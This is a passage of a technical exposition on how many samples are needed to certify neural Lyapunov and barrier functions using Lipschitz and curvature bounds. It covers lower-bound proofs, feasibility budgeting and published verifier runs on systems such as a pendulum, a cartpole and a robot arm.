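| 2 | 1.0 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 s | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 s | 276.1 s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 s | 632.6 s |

Refinement certified a faster decay in all six cases. It was much slower with two variables but faster with three. Its running time rose with the strength of the quadratic terms, because a larger $L_f$ requires deeper splitting. A second algorithm, which looks for the largest region with a given decay rate, ran on coupled oscillators with two to six state variables. The tests stopped at six even though the margin vanished at a single point.

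## The fewest samples any method can use

Any method that uses only sampled values and a Lipschitz constant, including adaptive refinement, needs a sample count $N$ that grows exponentially with the state dimension $n$. The proof is about as short as the certificate's.

### A violation hidden between the samples

Suppose that $V$ equals $m$ at every sample, and that some state $x_0$ in the region is at a distance $r > m/L$ from the nearest sample. Consider the function

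$$\tilde V(x) = m - L\,\max\{0,\; r - \|x - x_0\|\}.$$

The function $\tilde V$ equals $m$ everywhere except inside the ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, where it dips in the shape of a cone. No sample lies inside that ball, so $\tilde V$ has the same sampled values as $V$. It also has Lipschitz constant $L$, but at $x_0$ it equals $m - Lr$, which is negative. For example, if $L = 1$, $m = 0.1$ and $r = 0.12$, then $\tilde V(x_0) = -0.02$.

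The constant function $m$ fits the same samples and is positive everywhere, so the samples and $L$ don't determine whether the region is safe. To rule out every such dip, the samples must form a cover with radius $\varepsilon < m/L$, which is the certificate inequality $m > L\varepsilon$. When all samples have the same value, the inequality is therefore both necessary and sufficient, and no method that uses only the samples and $L$ can certify the region without it.

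Choosing each sample based on the earlier values doesn't reduce the number needed. Suppose a deterministic method, run on the constant function $m$, declares the region safe after $N$ samples that leave a gap wider than allowed. On the $\tilde V$ that dips in this gap, the method's first sample is the same and returns the same value, so its second sample is the same too, and so on through all $N$. The method therefore wrongly declares $\tilde V$ safe.

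Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, calls this device a resisting oracle: it gives the same answer to every query, and the bad function is constructed only after the method has stopped. He applies it to minimizing a function on the unit box in the maximum norm. Divide the box into $p^n$ equal cubes. With fewer than $p^n$ samples, at least one cube has none, and the function could drop by $L/(2p)$ at its centre. Translated to certification, a margin $m$ on the unit box requires at least

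$$N \ge \left(\frac{L}{2m}\right)^n$$

samples. A cubic grid needs this many, apart from rounding, so in the worst case no method beats it. In the Euclidean norm, the volume bound (about $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ samples for the earlier 12-variable cube) now applies to every method.

Choosing samples at random doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose the region is divided into $p^n$ cubes, each just large enough to hide a violation. If a method draws $N$ samples by any random rule, some cube has probability at most $N/p^n$ of receiving a sample, so the method misses a violation in that cube with probability at least $1 - N/p^n$. To keep that probability below 1 percent, $N$ must be more than 99 percent of $p^n$.

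Measuring the gradient at each sample does not help either. A dip slightly narrower than the gap leaves $V$ unchanged in a small neighbourhood of every sample, so the gradients there stay the same.

### What unequal values prove

A trained $V$ usually takes different values at different samples. The lowest function that fits them all and has Lipschitz constant $L$ is

$$V_{\text{low}}(x) = \max_i \big\{ V(x_i) - L\,\|x - x_i\| \big\}.$$

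The samples therefore prove $V(x) > 0$ at exactly those points $x$ where $V(x_i) > L\|x - x_i\|$ for some $i$. To certify the whole region, the open balls of radius $V(x_i)/L$ around the samples must cover it. A different method can place the samples better, but $V$ and $L$ fix the radius of the ball around each sample. The number of balls needed depends on $V$.

### The count for a particular function

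*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) solves the closely related problem of maximizing a function $f$ and proving how close the result is to the true maximum. In one example, from nuclear engineering, higher values of $f$ mean a greater hazard, and a safety authority may want a guaranteed limit on the worst case.

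After each evaluation, the algorithm recommends a state and gives a bound on how far $f$ there falls short of the maximum. The bound has to be correct for every function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $\eta$ be the desired accuracy, $D$ the diameter of the region $K$, and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of $f$, which must be below the known $L$. With

$$I(\eta) = \int_K \frac{dx}{\big(\max f - f(x) + \eta\big)^n},$$

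their theorem places the smallest possible number of evaluations between

$$c\,\frac{\big(1 - \mathrm{Lip}(f)/L\big)^n}{1 + \ln(LD/\eta)}\; I(\eta) \;\;\le\;\; N \;\;\le\;\; C\,I(\eta).$$

The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the region, the norm, $n$ and $L$, but not on $f$ or $\eta$. The region must not have isolated points or infinitely sharp corners, so boxes and balls qualify.

For the upper bound, Bachoc and colleagues analyse an algorithm that divides the region into cells. On a cell with centre $c$ and radius $r$, $f$ is at most $f(c) + Lr$, and the algorithm always splits the cell where this bound is highest. The highest bound is never below $\max f$, because the cell containing the maximum has a bound at least that high. So if $f(c)$ is $g$ below the maximum, the algorithm splits the cell only if $r \ge g/L$. Samples where $f$ is about $g$ below the maximum stay roughly $g/L$ apart,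 which gives about $(L/g)^n$ of them per unit of volume. Adding these up over the region gives the integral. Near the maximum, splitting stops at a radius of about $\eta/L$, so $\eta$ keeps the integral finite there.

The lower bound again comes from hiding a cone, this time in the graph of $f$ instead of a constant function. Bachoc and colleagues take well-separated balls centred at states where $f$ is within some $\tilde\eta \ge \eta$ of its maximum. With too few samples, at least two balls contain none. The proof then uses two altered functions, made by adding a cone of height $8\tilde\eta$ to $f$ in one of these empty balls or subtracting it. The sampled values are the same for all three functions, so the algorithm recommends the same state. For one of the altered functions, the value at this state is at least $3\tilde\eta$ below the maximum, so a certificate of accuracy $\eta$ would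 be false.

Designing the algorithm with full knowledge of $f$ makes no difference, since the certificate must also hold for the altered functions. For example, any single evaluation of a constant function finds its maximum, but certifying that maximum to accuracy $\eta$ takes on the order of $(L/\eta)^n$ evaluations. Bachoc and colleagues note that the flatter a function is, the easier it is to recommend a good state and the harder it is to certify the recommendation. Quickly finding the lowest value of a safety function is therefore no evidence that a proof will be quick.

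The theorem describes how the number of samples grows as $\eta$ shrinks, but it can't predict the length of a run because the constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of more than $128^{2n}$, which is above $10^{50}$ at $n = 12$.

### From maximization to safety

Bachoc and colleagues don't discuss safety certificates, so the following is an inference from their theorem. Set $f = -V$, and let $m$ be the smallest value of $V$ anywhere on the region. Then $\max f - f(x) = V(x) - m$. An accuracy just below $m$ is enough to prove safety: the recommended state has $V \ge m$, and no other state can be lower by as much as $m$. With $\eta = m$ the denominator becomes $V(x)^n$, so a cell-splitting algorithm needs at most a constant times

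$$\int_K \frac{dx}{V(x)^n}$$

samples.

The lower bound doesn't transfer as directly, because a safety proof doesn't have to locate the minimum of $V$. But the requirement that balls of radius $V(x_i)/L$ cover the region gives one. At any state $x$ in the ball around $x_i$,

$$V(x) \;\ge\; V(x_i) - \mathrm{Lip}(V)\,\frac{V(x_i)}{L} \;=\; \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lip}(V)}{L}\Big)V(x_i).$$

The integral of $1/V^n$ over that ball is therefore at most $\mathrm{vol}(B_1)/(L - \mathrm{Lip}(V))^n$. Since the $N$ balls together cover $K$,

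$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\big(L - \mathrm{Lip}(V)\big)^n}{\mathrm{vol}(B_1)} \int_K \frac{dx}{V(x)^n}.$$

This bound is of the same kind as the theorem's, but it has an explicit constant and no logarithm. It reduces to the volume bound if $V$ is constant. The same formula holds for an invariance proof, with the residual $q$ and its Lipschitz constants replacing $V$ and its Lipschitz constants.

### When the Lipschitz constant is nearly exact

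The factor $(1 - \mathrm{Lip}(V)/L)^n$ appears because $V$ already has some of the slope that $L$ allows. A hidden cone can have a slope of at most $L - \mathrm{Lip}(V)$, so it has to be wider to reach the same depth, and fewer such cones fit in the region. With 12 variables, the factor is 0.28 if $L$ is ten times the smallest valid constant and 1/4,096 if it is twice that constant. If $L$ is only 10 percent too large, the factor is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, and the lower bound is usually too weak to be useful.

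For some functions the task does become that easy, including the previous section's ball example, $V(x) = 1 - \|x\|$ with $L = 1$. At the origin $V = 1$, so a single sample there proves that $V$ is positive everywhere within distance 1, including all states with $V \ge 0.1$. The adaptive counts in that example are not the minimum, because they are for a program that tests each cell only against its own centre. If the designer knows only that $L = 2$ is valid, however, $L - \mathrm{Lip}(V)$ equals 1 and the lower bound equals those adaptive counts. No method can then use fewer than 13 samples with two variables or $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ with 12.

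Bachoc and colleagues prove a similar result for the function $L\|x\|$ on the unit ball. With two or more variables, an algorithm that starts at the centre and is given the exact value of $L$ finds and certifies the maximum in two evaluations, although the integral grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^{n-1}$. This algorithm, which Piyavskii and Shubert published independently in 1972, uses every sample to bound $f$ at every state, so one sample can rule out many cells. But the algorithm has to solve a global optimization problem at each step, and the time this takes is believed to grow as a power of $N$ whose exponent rises with $n$. The cell-splitting algorithm takes time of order $N \ln N$, not counting the evaluations.

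An exact $L$ doesn't always help. Suppose $V$ is flat at height $m$ over most of the region and reaches slope $L$ only in one corner. Then $\mathrm{Lip}(V) = L$ and the lower bound is zero. But a cone with slope $L$ still fits anywhere in the flat part, so every ball there with a radius above $m/L$ must contain a sample. The number of samples needed depends on the slope where the margin is thin, which $\mathrm{Lip}(V)/L$ doesn't measure because it uses the steepest slope in the region.

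Overestimating $L$ increases the number of samples every method needs. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz (2023), in *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-order Optimization*, note that when the maximum is in the interior of the region and $\eta$ is small, the lower bound grows at least as fast as $(L/\mathrm{Lip}(f))^n$ as $L$ increases. A grid needs $k^n$ times as many samples when $L$ is $k$ times too large, and the lower bound shows that this growth is not specific to grids. If no valid $L$ is known, no number of evaluations gives a finite certificate, because an arbitrarily steep bump could lie between the samples.

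### Locating the zero level set

A designer often wants to find where $V$ is positive instead of checking a given region, which means locating the boundary. In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (2021), Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study how many evaluations of $V$ it takes to find a set that contains every state with $V = 0$ and no state with $|V| > \eta$.

The boundary is itself large. The packing number of a set at scale $r$ is the largest number of its points that are all more than $r$ apart. For any continuous $V$ that takes both signs on a box, they prove that the packing number of the zero level set is at least a constant times

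$$\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{n-1}.$$

In this sense the level set has at least $n - 1$ dimensions.

To see why, we can take two small balls of the same size, with $V$ negative on one and positive on the other. Each ball contains a flat $(n - 1)$-dimensional disc through its centre, perpendicular to the line between the centres. We join each point of one disc to the matching point of the other with a straight line. These lines are parallel, and $V$ changes sign along each one, so each line crosses the level set. The crossings are at least as far apart as the lines.

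With 12 variables, halving the resolution $r$ therefore multiplies the packing number by about 2,048 or more as $r$ becomes small. Training can change the shape of the boundary but not this exponent. By contrast, a function typically reaches its maximum at only finitely many states, so the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum can grow as slowly as $\ln(1/\eta)$.

In the worst case, locating the level set is as hard as covering the whole region. Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations is of order

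$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\right)^{n/\beta},$$

where $\beta = 1$ if $V$ is only known to be Lipschitz and $\beta = 2$ if its gradient is Lipschitz too. Intermediate degrees of smoothness give values in between. Their proof compares the zero function with a function that has a single bump of height $2\eta$. For the zero function the only correct answer is the whole region, and for the other function that answer is wrong. A method that misses the bump can't tell which function it has.

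A uniform grid achieves this rate. Bachoc and colleagues' algorithm, which discards cells where $V$ is too far from zero, can use fewer samples when $V$ is close to zero at few states. For convex functions with a Lipschitz gradient whose level set stays inside the box, it reduces the exponent from $n/2$ to $(n-1)/2$, or from 6 to 5.5 with 12 variables. They prove that no deterministic method can achieve a lower exponent for these functions.

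### What smoothness saves

Smoothness lowers the number of samples needed because a smooth function can't dip as sharply between them. In one dimension, a dip of half-width $r$ can be $Lr$ deep if only the slope is limited. If instead the second derivative is at most $H$ and the dip has to join its surroundings smoothly, it can be at most $Hr^2/4$ deep. Hiding a violation of depth $m$ then takes a half-width of at least $2\sqrt{m/H}$, which is much wider than $m/L$ when $m$ is small.

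To use this, a program can evaluate $V$ at the corners of each grid cell and interpolate between them. Bachoc and colleagues bound the interpolation error by $nHs^2$, where $s$ is the grid spacing and $H$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the maximum norm. Applying the standard one-dimensional error bound along each axis in turn improves this to $nHs^2/8$. The interpolated value is an average of the corner values, so if they are all at least $m$, the cell is safe when

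$$s < \sqrt{\frac{8m}{nH}}.$$

For a cube of width 2 with $n = 12$, $H = 1$ and $L = 1$ in the maximum norm, the two methods need:

| Margin $m$ | Samples, using $L$ | Samples, using $H$ | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $10^{12}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | $10^{24}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 0.001 | $10^{36}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ |

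When the margin $m$ is small, dividing it by 10 multiplies the first count by $10^{12}$ but the second by only about $10^6$, as if the system had six variables instead of 12. At a margin of 0.01 and a billion evaluations a second, the run would take three years instead of 32 million years. At a margin of 0.1, the second count is barely smaller than the first.

The program also needs a proven upper bound on $H$, and the number of samples grows as $H^{n/2}$. With 12 variables, a bound of 100 instead of 1 multiplies that number by about $10^{12}$, which makes the method worse than the Lipschitz grid at a margin of 0.01. A network with ReLU activations generally has no finite $H$, because its gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. To use smoothness, a designer must therefore choose a smooth activation such as tanh before training.

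Bachoc and colleagues conjecture that higher derivatives would lower the exponent further. If $V$ has $k$ continuous derivatives and the $k$th is Lipschitz, the exponent would be $n/(k+1)$. The constants and the bounds on the derivatives would still depend on the dimension.

### Which methods the bounds apply to

All these lower bounds assume that a method knows only the values of $V$ at the states it evaluates and a limit on the slope or curvature of $V$, and that its conclusion must be correct for every function within that limit. The evaluations need not be exact. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds when each evaluation has an adjustable error and more accurate evaluations require more resources. The error allowed at a state is proportional to the gap between its value and the maximum, plus $\eta$. In a safety problem, a rough simulation would therefore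 be enough at states with a large margin.

Knowing more about $V$ can reduce the number of samples needed because it rules out some functions that could hide a violation. For example, if $V$ never decreases when a coordinate increases, its smallest value on a box is at the lowest corner, so a single sample there certifies the whole box. The cone-shaped dip is then impossible because it would require $V$ to decrease as some coordinate increases.

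A verifier that reads the network's weights has the most knowledge of all, since the weights determine $V$ completely. The function with the hidden dip has the same sampled values, but it is a different function and would need different weights. Take the two-neuron network from the section on Lipschitz constants and add 0.1 to its output:

$$V(a,b) = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(4a - b) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

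On the square with $a$ between −3 and −2 and $b$ between −5 and −4, both neurons are off and $V$ equals 0.1. With $L = 4$ in the 1-norm, each sample certifies a ball of radius 0.025 and area 0.00125, so any method that only samples $V$ needs at least 800 samples to cover the square. Interval bound propagation shows that both neurons are off and certifies the square in one pass.

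## Working out in advance whether a run is feasible

A designer with a fixed computing budget can work backward from the number of samples it allows to find the largest feasible state dimension or the smallest feasible margin. A short pilot run then shows how many samples adaptive refinement is likely to save.

### From a budget to a dimension

On a cube of width 2, a cubic grid with Euclidean covering radius $\varepsilon$ needs $\lceil \sqrt{n}/\varepsilon \rceil^n$ samples. The last three columns give the largest $n$ for which this many samples fit the budget. The times assume a billion evaluations a second.

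| Budget | Time | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^9$ | 1 second | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| $10^{12}$ | 17 minutes | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| $10^{15}$ | 12 days | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| $10^{18}$ | 32 years | 11 | 9 | 7 |

Increasing the number of evaluations from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ makes it feasible to handle one or two more variables. Each new variable multiplies the count by roughly $1.6\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, which is about 50 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and nearly 400 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Tightening the Lipschitz constant $L$ can help more than adding hardware. With eight variables, lowering $L$ by a factor of 2.4 reduces the number of evaluations needed about a thousandfold.

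If the dimension is fixed, the budget determines the smallest margin a run can certify. A budget of $N$ allows $k = \lfloor N^{1/n} \rfloor$ samples per axis, so the covering radius on this cube is $\sqrt{n}/k$, and $m/L$ has to exceed it. With $10^{12}$ evaluations, this radius is 0.024 for six variables, 0.09 for eight and 0.35 for 12. Since $V/L$ never exceeds the distance to the zero level set, this budget can certify a 12-variable cube of width 2 only if that set stays at least 0.35 away from the cube.

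These figures are for the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, $10^{12}$ evaluations cover 12 variables at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but $L$ is usually larger in that norm.

### What one evaluation costs

A billion evaluations a second is optimistic for anything but a small network. Badings and colleagues use networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, so one pass takes about 33,000 multiplications and as many additions. Checking the invariance residual at a state takes one pass through the policy and two through $V$, at the state and at its successor. The three passes take about 200,000 operations, not counting the dynamics. A GPU that sustains $10^{13}$ operations a second would check 50 million states a second, so $10^{12}$ checks would take five and a half hours instead of 17 minutes.

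Random noise increases the computation needed for each sampled state. Badings and colleagues bound the certificate's average value at the next state by dividing the range of the noise into cells and bounding the network on each cell. If the noise has two components and each is divided into ten intervals, every sampled state needs 100 of these bounds.

Each sample can be checked independently, so processors can divide the work without communicating. How much a GPU helps depends on the size of the job. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) timed the same verifier on a desktop processor and on an NVIDIA RTX 4090. For a six-variable quadrotor, the longest check took 1.9 hours on the processor and 8.4 minutes on the GPU, a factor of 14. For a pendulum, one check took 0.03 seconds on the processor and 0.31 seconds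 on the GPU, because the GPU's fixed startup time was longer than the computation itself.

A uniform grid needs almost no memory, because the program can compute each state from its index and keep only the lowest value so far. Adaptive refinement must also store the undecided cells, and their number depends on the search order. If the program splits all the cells of one size before moving to the next, it must hold a whole level in memory. A billion eight-variable cells, each stored as a centre and eight half-widths in single precision, take 64 gigabytes. If the program instead searches depth-first, following one cell down to its smallest pieces before starting another, it holds only the siblings along one path. In practice, it can search depth-first in batches just large enough to keep the GPU busy.

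### A pilot run

The budget table assumes the same spacing everywhere. How much refinement can save depends on how often $V/L$ is small, and a designer can estimate this from a few thousand samples:

1. Draw $P$ states at random from the region and evaluate $V$ at each. If any value is zero or negative, stop and retrain.
2. Divide the values by a proven $L$ and look at their distribution, especially the lowest ones.
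3. Estimate the number of cells that refinement would need.
4. Multiply by the measured time per cell and compare the result with the budget.

For step 3, a cubic cell passes if its half-diagonal is less than $V/L$, so its side can be almost $2V/(L\sqrt{n})$. Adding up the cells over the region $K$ gives

$$N \;\approx\; \mathrm{vol}(K)\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)^{n} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(\frac{L}{V(x_i)}\right)^{n}.$$

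As in the ball example, halving cells can raise this count by a factor of up to $2^n$.

Suppose a pilot run on a cube of width 2 gives the shares below. The last two columns show how many cells each group of states adds if the system has 6 or 12 variables.

| $V/L$ | Share of samples | Cells, $n = 6$ | Cells, $n = 12$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 60% | 490 | $2.6 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 0.4 | 30% | 16,000 | $5.3 \times 10^{10}$ |
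| 0.2 | 9% | 300,000 | $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | $1.9 \times 10^{6}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | $1.4 \times 10^{7}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

With six variables the total is 16 million, or about a billion if halving multiplies it by the full factor of 64. A uniform grid would need 14 billion. The six-variable run is feasible and worth starting. With 12 variables the total is $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, and almost all of it comes from one sample in a thousand. Leaving out the lowest 1 percent of states would cut this by a factor of nearly 200,000, but $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ cells would remain even before the allowance for halving.

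The estimate is usually too low, because a pilot can miss the states where $V/L$ is smallest, which need the most cells. A pilot of 10,000 random samples has about a 5 percent chance of missing a part of the region that fills 0.03 percent of the volume. If $V/L$ is 0.01 there, the six-variable run needs an extra 65 billion cells, 4,000 times the estimate. Running gradient descent from the lowest pilot samples helps find such states, which can then be added to the estimate as a separate group with a guess at its volume. Even then, a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the run will finish, though a high one can show that it is infeasible.

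Random descents give another estimate and account for the program's actual splitting rule. Each descent starts by applying the cell test to the whole region. Whenever a cell fails, the descent splits it and tests one of its children, chosen at random, until a cell passes. If every split produces $b$ children and the descent ends after $d$ splits, then $b^d$ is an unbiased estimate of the number of final cells. Its average over many descents therefore tends to the true number, though rare deep descents dominate this average too. Each descent takes only $d + 1$ tests, and the test can include interval bounds or anything else that the real run will use.

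If the estimate exceeds the budget, the designer can tighten the local bound on $V$ at the low states or retrain, as with failed cells. The designer can also leave those states out, but an invariance proof allows this only if the smaller set is itself invariant. The designer therefore has to choose a higher level set of $V$ and check that trajectories stay inside it. If most of the count comes from ordinary states, a full cover with this function is infeasible.

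### Compared with solving for the value function on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a value function directly instead of checking a trained one. The true value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation. A grid solver stores a value at every node and steps backwards in time. At each step it updates every node from its neighbours, using the best control against the worst disturbance.

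With $k$ nodes per axis, the solver stores $k^n$ numbers. Standard explicit schemes are stable only if the time step shrinks with the grid spacing, so the work grows like $k^{n+1}$. At 100 nodes per axis in single precision, one copy of the grid takes 400 megabytes with four state variables, 40 gigabytes with five and 4 terabytes with six.

The number of samples a certificate needs also grows exponentially with state dimension, but sampling avoids the grid solver's storage and repeated passes. The check at each sample doesn't depend on its neighbours, so a run can use separate machines, resume after a crash, and stop at the first counterexample. However, sampling requires a candidate $V$ first, and training may never produce a valid one, whereas the grid solver needs no training and approximates the largest safe set.

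The grid solution is not automatically a proof, because the scheme has numerical error and gives no exact information about states between nodes. For a system with few variables, a designer can interpolate the grid solution, use the result as $V$, and certify its residual with samples.

### Branch and bound with curvature

Wei and colleagues' verifier is the most detailed recent example of a search that goes beyond the plain Lipschitz test. They train a Lyapunov function $v$ and a controller together, for continuous-time systems with a bounded disturbance. The verifier must prove that $v$ is positive away from the rest point, that $v$ decreases along trajectories, and that a small excluded ball around the rest point lies inside the claimed level set. Like Siegelmann and colleagues' check, this shows only that trajectories end up near the rest point.

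The cells cover only the state variables, because Wei and colleagues add the disturbance's worst-case effect to the rate of change at each state. This effect is the length of the gradient of $v$ in the disturbed directions times the size of the disturbance.

Each condition has the form $\Phi(x) \ge 0$. For a box with centre $c$, half-widths $h_i$ and half-diagonal $r$, the verifier computes up to three lower bounds on $\Phi$ and takes the highest:

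- from the slope: $\Phi(c) - Lr$
- from the gradient at the centre and a bound $H$ on the curvature: $\Phi(c) - \sum_i |\partial_i \Phi(c)|\,h_i - \tfrac12 H r^2$
- from the second derivatives at the centre as well, with a remainder that uses a bound on the third derivatives and shrinks like $r^3$

The bound from the slope is the ordinary certificate inequality. The other bounds are tighter where $\Phi$ is locally flatter than $L$ allows. For example, consider one variable with $L = 1$, $H = 2.2$, a gradient of 0.2 at the centre and a half-width of 0.05. The slope bound limits the drop in $\Phi$ from its value at the centre to 0.05, and using the gradient and curvature lowers that limit to 0.013.

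All this requires proven bounds on the derivatives. Wei and colleagues make $v$ a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant and the smooth activation tanh, and prove formulas that bound its second and third derivatives from its weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a Lipschitz constant of 1, their simplified formula gives $H \le 2.2$.

The decrease condition isn't smooth, because the controller uses ReLU and clips its output. For this condition, the verifier expands $v$ and the dynamics separately and uses only a Lipschitz constant for the controller. Its global constant here includes a term for how fast the gradient of $v$ varies, which Liu and colleagues left out.

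The search goes level by level. At each level the verifier finds the lowest of the lower bounds, and also the lowest of a set of upper bounds on the minimum of $\Phi$, such as its value at a centre. Then it applies these rules:

1. If the lowest upper bound is negative, $\Phi$ is negative somewhere, so the verifier reports failure.
2. If every lower bound is nonnegative, it reports success.
3. If the two lowest bounds differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$, it also reports success.
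4. If the search has reached its maximum depth, it reports that the result is unknown.
5. Otherwise it halves every box with a negative lower bound along its longest side, drops the pieces that lie in the excluded region, and continues.

Rule 3 proves only $\Phi \ge -\delta$. Wei and colleagues set $\delta = 10^{-6}$, which is harmless for the pendulum. But for their three largest systems, the decrease they require at the edge of the excluded ball is between $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so $v$ could still rise slightly there if a run ended by rule 3. They don't report which rule ended each run, but a gap of $10^{-6}$ takes extremely small boxes, so rule 2 probably ended most of them. Subtracting $\delta$ from $\Phi$ before the search would make rule 3 prove $\Phi \ge 0$.

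They also bound the number of boxes in the worst case. With slopes alone it is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,L\,a}{2\delta}\right)^{n}\mathrm{vol}(K),$$

where $a$ is the ratio of the longest to the shortest side of the starting box, or 2 if that is larger. For a cube this is $2^n$ times the cubic grid count with $\delta$ as the margin. With curvature, the exponent drops from $n$ to $n/2$, the same gain from smoothness as in the lower bounds.

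These formulas are useless as forecasts. For the positivity check on an eight-variable robot arm, they give about $10^{54}$ boxes using slopes and $2 \times 10^{31}$ using curvature, yet the check took nine seconds. The formulas assume that the search continues until the gap is below $\delta$, but a real run stops as soon as every box passes. A pilot run on the actual function is a much better guide to feasibility.

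The measured gain from curvature depends strongly on dimension. For the pendulum, the decrease check took 0.17 seconds with slopes alone and 0.71 seconds with all three bounds, because the search was already short and computing the derivatives took extra time. For a cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the check with slopes alone had not finished after four hours, but with all three bounds it took 13 seconds.

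For example, the cartpole controller's prescribed constant is 84, which alone contributes about 59 to the slope bound for the decrease condition. If the smallest rate of decrease were 0.01, a uniform grid over just the claimed level set would need about $6 \times 10^{14}$ samples, even though the system has only four state variables.

### A barrier function built on the samples

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* makes the samples part of the function. The method connects the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, simplices. $V$ is linear on each simplex, and an optimization program chooses its values at the corners. With positive values marking safe states, every corner $x$ of simplex $i$ has to satisfy

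$$V(x^+) - \gamma_i V(x) > b\,L_f\,c_i ,$$

where $b$ bounds the slope of $V$, $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and $c_i$ is the diameter of the simplex. The left side is the invariance residual with $\gamma_i = 1 - \alpha$, except that the program chooses a separate nonnegative $\gamma_i$ for each simplex. Outside the safe set it can choose a large one, which makes the condition easy to satisfy where it doesn't matter. The usual allowance for $(1-\alpha)V$ is missing because $V$ is linear on the simplex, so its values at the corners determine it exactly.

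The product of $\gamma_i$ and $V(x)$ makes the problem nonconvex, so the program solves a sequence of convex approximations. It first searches for any valid function and then enlarges the safe set. Once every corner passes the check, the function needs no separate verification.

The mesh limits which sets the method can find. In the nonlinear example, on a square of side 2, the mesh spacing is 0.02 and $L_f$ is 4.05, so $L_f c_i$ is 0.115. A state on the boundary of the safe set must therefore move at least 0.115 into the set in one step.

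Adaptive refinement didn't reduce the sample count in the published test. For a linear system, a uniform mesh used 441 states, while an adaptive run started with four times the spacing and ended with 453 states, after refining mostly near the boundary. A version with a control input kept the same 441 states but recorded a step for each of 21 inputs at every state, for a total of 9,261 steps.

The samples are not independent here, because all the corners belong to one optimization problem. The usual division of an $n$-dimensional cube produces $n!$ simplices, so a mesh with 20 intervals per axis has 800 triangles in two dimensions and 46 billion simplices in six.

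### What published runs achieved

The slope bound in the table applies to the dynamics in the barrier-function runs and to the certificate in the other runs. The times from Badings and colleagues include training the certificate, while those from Wei and colleagues cover only the decrease check, with one hidden layer in $v$.

| System | $n$ | Region | Slope bound | Samples or cells | Hardware | Time | Outcome |
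| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* | 2 | square of side 1.25 | 0.5837 | 441 | up to 8 CPU threads | 10,000 solves, from about 1 s each | safe set found |
| Nonlinear system, same source | 2 | square of side 2 | 4.05 | 10,201 | up to 8 CPU threads | 78 solves, up to about 110 s each | safe set found |
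| Pendulum, Wei and colleagues | 2 | half-widths π and 3 | 1 | not reported | RTX 4090 | 0.7 s | proved |
| Triple integrator, Badings and colleagues | 3 | state space outside the target | computed from weights | none in main text | RTX 4090 | 7.6 min | proved at 99.9999% |
| Four-variable test, Badings and colleagues | 4 | state space outside the target | computed from weights | none in main text | RTX 4090 | within 90 min | proved at up to 99.99% for 5 of 10 seeds |
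| Cartpole, Wei and colleagues | 4 | half-widths 0.4 to 1.4 | 1 | not reported | RTX 4090 | 13 s | proved |
| Cartpole, slopes only | 4 | same | 1 | not reported | RTX 4090 | over 4 h | timed out |
| Quadrotor, Wei and colleagues | 6 | half-widths 0.3 to 1.4 | 1 | not reported | RTX 4090 | 8.4 min | proved |
| Robot arm, Wei and colleagues | 8 | half-widths 0.5 to 1.4 | 1 | not reported | RTX 4090 | 9.5 h | proved |

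The barrier-function runs used exact or nearly exact Lipschitz constants. For the linear system, the constant 0.5837 is the norm of the system's matrix. For the nonlinear system, the largest slope on the square, calculated from the equations, is about 4.03, so 4.05 is valid and only slightly larger than necessary. Badings and colleagues compute valid but not exact bounds, and Wei and colleagues set theirs when they build the network. By contrast, the two-variable runs of Mulagaleti and Del Prete used an estimated constant for the closed loop.

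The runs also differ in how much of the state space they cover. The barrier-function method checks every triangle in the square. Badings and colleagues skip the target and the cells where the certificate already exceeds its safety threshold. Wei and colleagues check positivity on the whole box except for a small ball, but they check decrease only inside the claimed level set. For the cartpole, that set fills 5.4 percent of the box.

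This share shrinks with dimension. In a separate test on a ring of coupled variables, the level set filled 87 percent of the cube with two variables, 30 percent with four, 6 percent with six and 0.9 percent with eight. Most of the decline is geometric, since the largest ball inside a cube fills 79, 31, 8 and 1.6 percent of it in those dimensions. Even when an eight-variable box is verified, less than a hundredth of it may be known to be safe.

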